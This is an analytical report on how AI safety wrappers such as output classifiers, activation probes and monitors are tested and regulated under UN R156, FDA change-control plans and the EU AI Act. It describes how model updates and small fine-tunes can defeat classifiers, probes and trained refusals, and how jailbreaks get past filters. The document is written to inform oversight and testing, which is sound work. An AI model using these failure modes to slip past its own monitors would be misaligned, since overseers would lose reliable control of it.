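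The problems with Regulation 156 are better documented. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* lists a February 2026 action plan for implementation issues and several papers on vehicles that more than one company builds. An ambulance, for instance, may have one company's chassis and another's body, and it isn't obvious who should assess an update that affects both. The same question arises when one company's wrapper governs another company's model.

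According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, officials also clarified that, under the amended regulation, every approval the manufacturer assesses during updates needs an identification number unless the manufacturer plans no software updates for the system.

Countries don't fully trust each other's audits either. Several delegations at a UN meeting opposed automatic recognition of certificates for management systems, according to a meeting record published by GlobalAutoRegs. A developer whose update process passed an audit in one country might therefore need another audit elsewhere.

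### A new base model under the same wrapper

Suppose a developer has approval for an output classifier and wants to fine-tune the base model so that it gives better customer service. A plan in the FDA's style could allow this if the model gains no new tools or types of output, and if tests show that:

- the classifier misses less than 1% of the updated model's harmful outputs,
- the model without the wrapper produces harmful output on fewer than 1 in 10,000 typical requests,
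- the model's score on a test of hacking ability stays below a fixed maximum, and
- false positives stay below a fixed rate.

By the rule of three, the developer would need to test about 300 harmful outputs without a miss to show a miss rate below about 1%, and about 30,000 typical requests without a harmful output to show that the model produces one less than about once in 10,000 requests. But if harmful outputs are that rare, collecting 300 of them would take about 3 million typical requests. The developer would probably collect them instead from a version of the model trained to answer everything, as in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, but that version's harmful outputs may differ from the real model's.

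A plan could also cover an activation probe. The protocol might require the developer to reset the probe's threshold after each update and then reject the update if detection has fallen by more than 2 percentage points. The probe that lost 4.5 points after Shire and Kim reset its threshold would fail this test. The developer could then retrain the probe if the plan also listed retraining as a permitted change and set tests for it.

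A new generation of the model is much harder to include. The developer would have to describe its new abilities before training it, which nobody can do reliably. The model could pass every planned test and still be dangerous in a way the tests don't cover. In the FDA's patient monitor example, the manufacturer notices the new ability and wants to advertise it. But a language model's ability to find software flaws matters even if the developer never mentions it, and the developer may discover it only after release.

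A process approval doesn't require predictions. Once the new model exists, the developer checks whether the old test results still cover it. For a new generation, the answer should nearly always be no, so the developer would submit the actual model and wrapper to the authority for retesting.

This method is harder to apply to modest updates. A car maker can check an update against the technical rules for steering and brakes, but AI has no comparable list of properties that an update must not change. The developer would have to judge which updates matter, and it has a commercial reason to decide that few do. Anthropic's commitments to the US government have the same weakness.

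### When another company updates the model

A company that rents its base model from a supplier may not know when the model is updated. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA asked how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. The options the FDA is considering range from keeping internal records of a change to seeking authorisation before making it, and include change control plans.

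Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the FDA's paper as saying that the agency would evaluate the final device as deployed, "and not the foundation model standing alone". By the same reasoning, a regulator would evaluate a wrapper and its model together. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, advises them to negotiate fixed model versions and advance notice of changes. In 2024 it asked the FDA whether rerunning a test every night would be enough to catch unannounced updates.

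A nightly test would catch large changes but not small ones. Suppose a company sends 300 new jailbreak prompts each night, and normally about three (1%) get a harmful answer past the wrapper. If an update raises the rate to 5%, about 15 will get through and the company will notice at once. If the rate rises to 2%, about six will get through, but six or more would get through by chance on about one night in 12 even without an update. The company would need several nights' results to tell the difference.

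The FDA also asked about a voluntary "master file", in which a model's developer would give the agency confidential information, such as the model's guardrails and a commitment to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications, much as a card evaluator uses the chip laboratory's confidential findings. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a file would not authorise the model for any use, so each device maker would still have to show its own product is safe. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information.

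None of these ideas is policy yet. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the FDA has not said whether the ideas would need new laws. One idea is to accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it.

Lenz also points out that a generative AI device's performance may drift without any distinct change to the device. Tests run only after a change would miss this drift. Text classifiers can drift too, so a plan for a wrapper would need tests at regular intervals as well as after each model update.

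## Does the EU AI Act assess a wrapper on its own?

The EU's AI Act is a 2024 law that regulates AI systems by risk. Most systems need no approval, but a "high-risk" system has to pass a conformity assessment before its provider can sell it in the EU. The provider is the company that markets the system under its own name. A wrapper can be part of a high-risk system, and occasionally it is one itself. Even then, the assessment usually covers the whole product around the wrapper.

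### What counts as a safety component

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amended Act defines a safety component as a part of a product "or of an AI system" that either fulfils a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails. The 2024 version already included the words "of an AI system". The amendment added a final clause, under which a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property.

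A classifier that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make nerve gas seems to fit this definition, because it is part of an AI system and its purpose is to prevent injuries. A filter against swearing doesn't fit. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat serious psychological trauma as harm to health, so a filter for messages that encourage self-harm probably fits too. The guidelines don't count reputational harm or purely financial loss as endangerment.

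The provider sets a component's intended purpose in its instructions, marketing and technical documents, but it can't avoid the definition of a safety component just by describing the component as a convenience. New Article 6(1a) excludes AI that serves only non-safety purposes, such as efficiency or quality control, but Article 6(1b) still includes such AI if its failure would endanger health and safety.

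In one example from the Commission's draft, AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component if a fault could cause carbon monoxide to form, even though its purpose is to save energy. AI that only plans the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because a fault would cause a cold room or a higher bill. By the same reasoning, a router that sends easy questions to a cheaper model might be a safety component if a wrong choice could lead to dangerous medical advice.

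### The link to a regulated product

A wrapper that fits the definition is not automatically high-risk. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

- It is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act.
- That law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

The definition mentions components of an AI system, but the first condition mentions only components of a product. The laws in Annex I cover products like toys, lifts and medical devices. An ordinary chatbot is none of these, so the nerve gas filter is a safety component that isn't high-risk.

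The Commission's draft treats a product as meeting the second condition even where product law lets the manufacturer skip the outside assessment by following certain technical standards. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that this reading covers more systems than businesses may have assumed. Article 6(1c), also new, excludes products that need an outside assessment only for other reasons, such as radio interference.

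Paragraph 31 of the draft comes closest to directly answering whether a wrapper that meets both conditions can be assessed separately. Under that paragraph, a safety component should be "evaluated as part of the product's overall safety assessment", even if its supplier also sells it independently. This applies whether the component is built in or runs as a remote service.

The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The European Commission also missed the deadline of 2 February 2026 given in *Article 6*, its online copy of the rule. The draft appeared on 19 May, comments closed on 23 July, and the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still presented the text as a draft in September. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final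 version by the end of 2026.

One of the draft's clearest examples is a camera system that stops a robot when a person enters its work area. The July amendment has already made this example out of date by moving machinery to Section B of Annex I, which also covers cars and aircraft. Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, the Commission has to add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

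### Water, power and other critical infrastructure

Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI that are high-risk even when no regulated product is involved. These include using AI as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

Suppose a water company lets an AI agent control its pumps, and an AI monitor blocks any command that could burst a pipe. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft guidelines require a safety component to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity directly, which this monitor does. But the monitor is high-risk only if the authorities have also designated the water company a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The monitor's supplier may not know whether they have, because the company doesn't have to disclose its designation. The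 company can instead demand high-risk compliance when it buys the monitor.

A filter that stops hackers from jailbreaking the agent would probably not count as a safety component. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that the draft distinguishes safety components from cybersecurity components. The European Commission's example of a safety component is AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Separating safety from cybersecurity is awkward for wrappers because someone might jailbreak the agent to make it burst a pipe.

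This category comes closest to an assessment of a wrapper alone, because the monitor itself can be the high-risk system. But the monitor's provider carries out the assessment. In SpringLex's (2024) online copy of the Act, seven of the eight areas in Annex III use internal control, which involves no outside body. In ISO/IEC's terms, this is a conformity assessment but not a certification.

### What the assessment covers

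The EU AI Act defines conformity assessment as the process of showing that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The requirements therefore apply to a system, and how much a wrapper contributes to meeting them depends on the rest of that system. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III* sets out the relevant articles.

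Under Article 8, the system must meet the requirements in light of its intended purpose and the state of the art. If a product contains the system, the provider must also make sure the product complies with product laws.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the risks from normal use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance. A wrapper is one of the measures against risk, but the remaining risk is b × m, so the wrapper's miss rate alone doesn't determine it.

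Even the supplier of the water company's monitor has to consider which agents the monitor is likely to interact with, because the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems".

Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider can achieve robustness with backups and fail-safe plans, and must protect the system against inputs designed to make it fail, which would include many jailbreaks. A model that falls short on its own could presumably pass with a good wrapper, and the assessor would then have to test the two together.

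A provider can't easily avoid this by presenting the wrapper and the model as separate systems. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, explains that under the draft guidelines, several AI systems count as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The rule is meant to stop companies from splitting up a system to escape the high-risk category.

Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. For products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, the amended Article 43(3) adds the AI Act's requirements to the assessment those laws already require. The outside assessors, called notified bodies, also examine the provider's quality management system.

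Each notified body may assess only the types of system in its designation. The amended Act lists codes for these types. Some codes stand for a product law, some for a kind of biometric system, such as emotion recognition, and others for a technology, such as generative AI or systems that process text. Assessors can combine the technology codes with a product or biometric code. The list has no code for wrappers, so a company that wanted an AI Act certificate for a chatbot filter would probably not find a notified body authorized to issue one.

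### What a wrapper's supplier has to provide

A provider that buys its wrapper from another company needs information from that company to complete the assessment. Under Article 25(4), the companies must specify in a written agreement what information, capabilities, technical access and other help the supplier will give. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a think-tank report, explains that this is meant to let providers that rely on outside suppliers comply fully with the Act.

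The July amendment explicitly extended this duty to AI models and made breaches punishable by fines. A company that builds a high-risk system by putting a bought-in classifier around a bought-in model therefore needs such an agreement with both suppliers. This strengthens the company's negotiating position, for instance when it asks for a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

Article 25(4) refers only to what is necessary, "based on the generally acknowledged state of the art", without listing what the supplier must hand over. The bank card scheme is much more specific about what the chip laboratory must pass on. A good agreement for a wrapper would probably cover miss rates for each kind of harm, a description of the test examples, successful attacks, and notice of updates. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

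The duty does not cover tools and components that a supplier releases under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose models. So a provider that builds on an open-source classifier may have to do all the testing itself.

### A filter for ordinary chatbots

Suppose a company sells a text classifier that blocks advice on self-harm. The classifier counts as an AI system because it infers a label from the text it receives. A fixed list of banned words probably wouldn't count as one. The table shows how the Act would treat the same classifier in three places.

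| Where the classifier runs | Is it high-risk? | Required assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's customer service chatbot | No | None |
| A chatbot that screens job applicants | The chatbot is, as a listed use in Annex III | The chatbot's provider assesses the whole system |
| A talking toy whose product law requires outside assessment | Yes, if the classifier protects the child's health | Part of the toy's assessment |

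The classifier's code and test results are identical in all three rows, so its supplier couldn't truthfully sell it as "approved under the AI Act" for general use.

A chatbot for general use may not belong in the first row. The European Commission writes in the general part of its draft that a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the chatbot ranking job applicants.

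A customer could also turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one, for example by putting the classifier into a toy, and would then become the provider. The European Commission's *Article 25*, an online copy of the amended text, shows that the original provider must supply technical documents, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This duty is more specific than the one in Article 25(4), but the original provider can avoid it by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many sellers of chatbot filters will probably do so.

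### A monitor inside an insulin pump

Suppose an insulin pump contains an AI model that sets the doses and a separate AI monitor that blocks any dose likely to push the patient's blood sugar too low. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the EU's Medical Devices Regulation among the laws in Annex I of the AI Act. If that regulation requires an outside body to assess the pump, the monitor is high-risk because its purpose is to prevent injury.

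The assessor examines the monitor as part of the pump. A result for the monitor alone would not be enough, as some invented figures show. Suppose the dosing model proposes a dangerous dose once in 10,000 times and the monitor misses 1% of these, so one dose in a million is dangerous. If 10,000 patients each receive a dose every five minutes, or 288 a day, about three dangerous doses are given each day. The monitor's 1% miss rate is clearly too high for this dosing model, though it could be acceptable with a better one.

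The dosing model is probably a safety component too, since a wrong dose can injure the patient. The manufacturer might argue that it isn't, because the monitor catches its errors. The Commission's gas example gives this argument some support, because the outcome there depends on whether the product's design lets a fault in the AI cause harm. The argument would apply the Simplex idea to the law, since a reliable monitor would exempt the complicated part from assessment. It would be more convincing for a pump with a simple mechanical limit on insulin per hour than for one whose monitor is another AI system that misses 1 dangerous dose in 100.

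If the pump's manufacturer sells the monitor with the pump under its own name, Article 25(3) makes the manufacturer the monitor's provider, even if another company built it. If a supplier sells the same monitor separately to five pump manufacturers, the monitor's test results could serve as evidence in all five assessments under paragraph 31 of the draft, but could not replace any of them.

Some details may still change for medical devices. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already give at least as much protection as the AI Act, so that some of the Act's requirements need not apply in full.

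### Dates and missing standards

None of these high-risk rules applies yet. The July amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. A system already on the market by the new date generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The manufacturer of an insulin pump first sold in July 2028 could therefore keep selling the same model without an AI Act assessment.

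The delay happened partly because the harmonised standards were not ready. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows them can presume that it meets the requirements they cover. In July 2026, the European Union still described the standards as delayed and told the Commission to have standards and guidance in place before the new dates.

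Manufacturers also need the standards to avoid assessment by a notified body. Where a product law lets a manufacturer skip this assessment by following harmonised standards, Article 43(3) allows it only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's common specifications, for all the AI Act's requirements. Providers also have no common benchmark for a wrapper. Article 9 requires them to set thresholds in advance, but they have to decide for themselves whether a miss rate of 1% or 5% is low enough.

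### The ban on sexual images made without consent

Article 5 includes a rule about safeguards. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including systems that do so by altering existing images.

A provider may not sell a system whose purpose is to generate such material, however good its wrapper is. For any other system, the ban depends partly on whether the system's design and capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. It also depends on whether the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse.

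| | Adequate safeguards | Inadequate safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Such material is a foreseeable, reproducible outcome | Allowed | Banned |
| It is not | Allowed | Allowed |

Recital 12, part of the amendment's explanatory introduction, lists possible safeguards, including prompt guardrails, content filters and abuse detection, but also refusal training and the removal of harmful material from the training data. A provider can therefore combine outer layers with changes to the model, and what matters is how well they work together.

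Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce in each specific case" the likelihood of such material. It sets no maximum rate. A filter that is adequate now could become inadequate when better ones appear, even if the model stays the same. Providers must also allow for foreseeable attempts to bypass the safeguards. A separate filter that users can delete would probably be inadequate as the only safeguard on a publicly downloadable image model, because deleting a filter is hardly a significant technical modification.

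Article 5 doesn't require an assessment before sale. The provider decides whether its safeguards are good enough, and the authorities can intervene afterwards. In most cases, the AI Office supervises a system if the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. National authorities supervise most others. A company that adds its own filter to another company's model may therefore answer to a different authority from a company that builds both the filter and the model.

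Testing is unusually hard here because a tester needs hundreds of attempts to show that attacks rarely succeed, and any successful attempt may create an illegal image. Recital 13 allows such tests for child sexual abuse material where national law provides a defence, so a test that is lawful in one EU country may be a crime in another. Testers can use harmless substitutes, but the results may not carry over to the real material.

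Under the ban on intimate images, a model update can also change a wrapper's legal position. Suppose an image generator can draw only cartoons of invented people, and its filter misses a fifth of requests for nudity. The ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, so the company doesn't breach it. The company then updates the model so that users can upload photographs and edit them realistically. It may now be selling a banned system, even though the filter still misses a fifth of the requests.

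## When does a model update reopen an assessment under the EU AI Act?

The provider of a high-risk AI system must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) of the Act defines this as a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. A new base model can easily affect compliance, so whether an update reopens the assessment depends largely on whether the provider planned for it in the initial assessment.

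### Planning a change in advance

Article 43(4) requires the new assessment even if the current customer keeps using the modified system. For systems that "continue to learn" once in use, the European Commission's *Article 43* does not count a change as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. This online copy doesn't yet show the July 2026 amendments.

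The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that these systems automatically adapt how they carry out their functions. A spam filter that adjusts to its user's corrections is an example. The allowance may not apply when a developer retrains a classifier or installs a new base model, because the developer is changing the system by hand. But the definition in Article 3(23) already excludes any change that the provider planned in the initial assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, considers both routes for a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment system.

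Article 43(4) itself doesn't require pass marks, which an FDA change control plan must include. Under Recital 128, the provider should have assessed the planned changes, but nobody can assess a model that doesn't exist yet. At most, the provider can assess a procedure, such as the tests that any replacement model must pass. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A plan to install "any later version" would make the rule pointless, but the Act doesn't specify how narrow a plan has to be.

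### What counts as affecting compliance

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that screens job applicants, which is a high-risk use. An output classifier blocks replies that hold an applicant's pregnancy against her. The invented figures below show what happens when the company installs a better base model whose discriminatory replies are harder to recognise.

| | Discriminatory replies produced | Share missed by the classifier | Replies let through |
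|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 in 500 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| New model | 1 in 5,000 | 60% | 1.2 in 10,000 |

Suppose also that the company had set itself a limit of 2 in 10,000. If a change "affects" compliance only when the system stops meeting the requirements, the company needs no new assessment. Schnurr reads the word more broadly, to include changes that alter how well a system meets the requirements. Recital 128 is broader still and covers any change that "may affect" compliance, which would include an untested new model.

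The *Blue Guide*, the Commission's general guidance on EU product rules, gives a more practical test. As Schnurr summarises it, an unforeseen change is substantial if it creates a different kind of hazard or raises the level of risk. The rise from 1 to 1.2 would count as substantial, but a fall would not.

The *Blue Guide* doesn't require a new assessment to repeat tests of anything the change leaves unaffected. If the chatbot also had an input classifier with fixed labels, the company could keep that classifier's old test results in the file, but it would have to test the output classifier again on the new model's replies. For a recruitment system, the company does the whole assessment itself and also decides whether the change was substantial.

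### Three kinds of update

Schnurr proposes that official guidance classify changes by where they occur in a system, with safeguards as a separate layer. Changes to that layer include replacing guardrails, reconfiguring filters and setting new safety thresholds, so a change to the wrapper can reopen an assessment, as a change to the model can.

**Replacing the base model under an existing wrapper** is almost certainly a substantial modification if the provider did not plan the change. Recital 128 gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance, and a new base model changes much more of what the system does. Keeping the same wrapper does not change this, because the requirements apply to the whole system.

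**Updating the wrapper but not the model** is a harder case. Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak on Friday and the provider has a retrained classifier ready on Monday. The new classifier catches the attack but also blocks more harmless replies, as Anthropic's did in June. If the provider has to complete a new assessment before deploying it, users remain exposed to a known attack until then.

Schnurr suggests borrowing a method from draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The method is to check whether an update introduces new threats, enables new attacks, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. A fix that only stops an attack would normally count as routine under this method. A provider could also plan for such fixes by listing retraining on new attacks in the initial assessment, with limits on misses and false positives.

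**A new threshold or fallback model** can alter the risk without any retraining. In one of Schnurr's examples, a personnel department uses the vendor's settings page to lower the cut-off for shortlisting candidates. A customer could change a wrapper's settings in the same way. Suppose the wrapper's classifier blocks replies that score above 0.5 and misses 5% of the discriminatory ones. The customer raises the threshold to 0.8 to reduce blocking, and the classifier now misses 12%. If this is a substantial modification, the customer becomes the system's provider and takes on all of a provider's duties, probably without realising it. The original provider could prevent this by testing a range of thresholds and locking the setting to that range.

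A fallback model answers users directly, so replacing it is much like replacing the base model.

### Linked systems and small steps

Updating one AI system can also weaken another that hasn't changed. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the rating to set its alarms on the ward afterwards. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patient data, under a plan declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward system now receives ratings unlike those it was tested on, and it may miss patients who are getting worse. A wrapper bought separately from its model faces the same risk when the model is updated.

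Small updates can also add up to a substantial change, which the provider may miss unless it compares every version with the original, as the FDA recommends. Schnurr suggests checking for this periodically, but adds that regulators should weigh such checks against the extra work.

Providers often test an update by sending some users to the new version and comparing the results. Schnurr notes that authorities could treat this as research, or they could treat it as putting the modified system into use, which could require a new assessment. A provider testing a new classifier could avoid part of this problem by running it on live traffic and recording its outputs without acting on them.

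### The rules for general-purpose models

The model inside a high-risk system usually comes under a different part of the Act from the system itself. A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as Claude or GPT, and its provider has had duties under the Act since August 2025. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. General-purpose models don't need a conformity assessment, so an update can't reopen one, but the provider's duties continue for as long as the model is in use.

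The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's lifecycle as starting with the large training run that gives the model its general abilities and including everything the provider does to it afterwards. A provider could therefore fine-tune a model until an activation probe no longer works on it, and it would still legally be the same model. This means a wrapper supplier can't use the legal definition to tell when its old test results have stopped applying.

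A good wrapper doesn't exempt a model's provider from these duties either. The provider of a model above the threshold may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the European Commission doesn't accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for that argument. It treats them only as ways to reduce a risk that the provider must keep assessing.

### When another company changes the model

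A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit is 2 × 10²⁵.

If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the general threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. In the example, that is about a sixth of the limit that would apply if the company knew the original figure.

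Few modifications are currently large enough to meet either limit. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". A company that puts its own classifier around a rented model hasn't trained the model, so it becomes the provider of a system but not of the model.

In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) object that some changes need little computing power but greatly alter a model's behaviour. They work in legal compliance and have advised or run companies that build on AI models. They also cite Hacker and Holweg, who would classify modifications by type and effect on risk, and who count fine-tuning as a substantial modification.

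The evidence on trained refusals supports the objection. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples badly weakened Llama 2's refusals, with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original model. The compute threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a company that did this as a provider, but the company would have little reason to expect it. If the model were part of a high-risk system, however, the same fine-tuning would probably be a substantial modification, because the test in Article 3(23) is the effect of a change, not its size.

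### What the Code of Practice requires

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail how a provider can meet Article 55. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Endal and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral among the companies that have committed to it.

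Signatories must use safety mitigations that are robust enough against deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks. The chapter's examples include input and output filters, trained refusals, and access limited to vetted users. The more a provider relies on a mitigation to call its model acceptably safe, the more thoroughly it has to test that mitigation. The provider must consider how well the mitigation works, whether anyone has got around it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change.

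The chapter also requires the provider to compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place to its risks at full abilities, much like the comparison between b and b × m. Evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter treats versions with different safeguards as one model, so Anthropic would have to include Mythos 5 when it assesses Fable 5.

Before release, the provider sends the EU's AI Office a model report that explains why the risks are acceptable. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which this explanation would no longer hold. These conditions work like the assumptions in an assume-guarantee contract. For example, a provider could write that its explanation holds only if the classifier misses less than 2% of the model's harmful outputs.

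The provider has to update the report if one of those conditions occurs, or if further training, new tools or a serious incident materially weakens its case. If the provider's own change triggers the update, it must finish a full risk assessment and the new report before releasing the change, although it can reuse earlier results that still apply. It normally updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

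These are good reasons to retest a wrapper, and they suit AI better than the Act's definition of substantial modification does. But the provider decides whether its own case has weakened, and the chapter doesn't require the AI Office's approval before release.

### Can evidence carry over to a "similarly safe" model?

The chapter reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. In most cases the reference model must itself have gone through a full risk assessment, and the AI Office must have its report. The provider then compares the two models for each type of risk. The new model qualifies if:

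- the provider foresees no materially different way in which it could cause that kind of harm,
- it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and
- the provider knows of no difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

The provider must also leave a wide enough safety margin for errors in the comparison. If the model qualifies, the provider can skip the outside evaluation for that risk and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly reports. The chapter has no similar exemption from testing the safeguards.

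The rule therefore lets evidence carry over only in part, and only to a model that is about as capable as the old one or less capable. A likely case is a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model behind the same text classifier. If the original scores 60% on a test of biology skills and the smaller version scores 48%, the provider has a good argument for relying on the original's outside evaluation for biological risks. A stronger successor doesn't qualify, although that is where a lasting wrapper certificate would be most valuable.

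Even when the new model is similar to the old one, capability benchmarks don't show whether the wrapper still works. Shire and Kim's probe for a Mistral model, for example, got much worse after an ordinary version change. A provider that hadn't tested its probe might truthfully say it knew of no difference in its safeguards. But now that researchers have published such failures, it could hardly call one unforeseeable. It would have to run the wrapper on the new model to know whether it still worked.

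Using another company's model as the reference is even harder, because the provider needs enough information about that model, including its parameters, to carry out a full risk assessment. Buyers of a closed model don't have that information.

### Proposals for clearer rules

The AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr recommends that they combine general criteria with lists of changes that do and don't count, and include worked examples that engineers can use. He thinks routine updates should not count, because a strict reading would discourage companies from improving their systems. He also wants clearer duties for companies to tell each other about changes. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the project, and all three would benefit from a lenient rule, though CERRE states that the conclusions are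 the author's own.

Endal and colleagues are more worried about important changes that are missed. They describe a cautious approach in which a company documents every adaptation of a general-purpose model as if the provider's duties applied. This takes little extra work if the company already keeps such records, but it doesn't show whether the wrapper still works.

Lists of routine changes would be useful for wrappers if they accounted for the type of wrapper. For a system with probes, Duan's results suggest that guidelines could treat quantisation as routine but require new tests after fine-tuning. The guidelines could not sensibly list "a minor model update" as routine, because even brief safety training can disrupt a probe.

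### Three companies and an unannounced update

These rules are hardest to apply when the model, the wrapper and the finished system come from different companies. Suppose the recruitment company rents its base model from one supplier and buys its classifier from another. The chatbot writes 100,000 replies a month, of which 200 are discriminatory, and the classifier misses 5% of those, so ten discriminatory replies get through each month.

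In May, the model supplier replaces the model with a newer version under the same name. The new version discriminates just as often but in different words, so the classifier now misses 20% of discriminatory replies and 40 get through each month. The recruitment company learns of this from complaints in September. By then about 160 have got through, compared with 40 if the old version had stayed in place.

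The model supplier may have done nothing wrong. Its duties concern systemic risks, and unfair treatment of 40 applicants a month is unlikely to count as one. It has to keep its documentation for customers up to date, but that isn't the same as warning them before a change. The classifier's supplier hasn't changed anything, and its test results are still correct for the old model. Without knowing it, the recruitment company has probably been selling a substantially modified system that hasn't had a new assessment.

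Schnurr finds that the Act contains little on how companies should notify each other of modifications. Read literally, the Act might even make the model supplier the new provider of the recruitment system, since anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. An authority would more likely hold the recruitment company responsible for using a model that could change without notice. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the original provider's duty to cooperate also applies when a substantial modification creates a new provider, but the new provider gets that help only after the modification.

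The written agreements required by Article 25(4) could fill the gap if they fixed the model version or guaranteed advance notice. A small customer may find it difficult to get such terms. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sold chatbots built on GPT-4 and struggled to make sure that OpenAI delivered the documentation it needed.

A recruitment company that gets advance notice still has to arrange the test. It has to pass the notice to the classifier's supplier, which normally has no contract with the model supplier. The classifier's supplier then needs examples of the new model's discriminatory replies, which are rare in ordinary use. The model supplier could produce these examples most easily, but it has little reason to help test another company's product.

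## What would a usable wrapper certificate contain, and who would issue it?

The recruitment company in the last example had sound test results for its classifier but no way to tell when they stopped applying. A certificate would help if it stated its limits precisely enough for a customer to check, after each update, whether it still applied.

### A specimen certificate

Suppose a supplier sells a text classifier that reads each request together with its reply and blocks help with cyberattacks. A customer uses it as a wrapper for a rented base model, Model M. An independent laboratory tests the two together and issues the certificate below. All figures in this example are hypothetical.

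| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object | Classifier version 2.3, with a digital fingerprint of its files |
| Harms covered | Working malware and practical help with breaking into computers |
| Models covered | Model M 4.0, and fine-tuned versions that pass the retests |
| Limits on the model | Scores below 50% on a named hacking test, refuses at least 90% of a fixed set of harmful requests, writes only English text and code, and has no tools |
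| Settings | Blocks at a score of 0.5 or more, and reads the whole reply before the user sees any of it |
| After a block | A fixed refusal message, or an answer from the fallback model, Model S 2.0 |
| Miss rate | 12 of 3,000 harmful replies, or 0.4% (95% upper bound 0.65%, limit 1%) |
| False positives | 30 of 3,000 harmless security questions, or 1% (upper bound 1.4%, limit 2%) |
| Fallback model | 9 harmful answers to 3,000 harmful requests |
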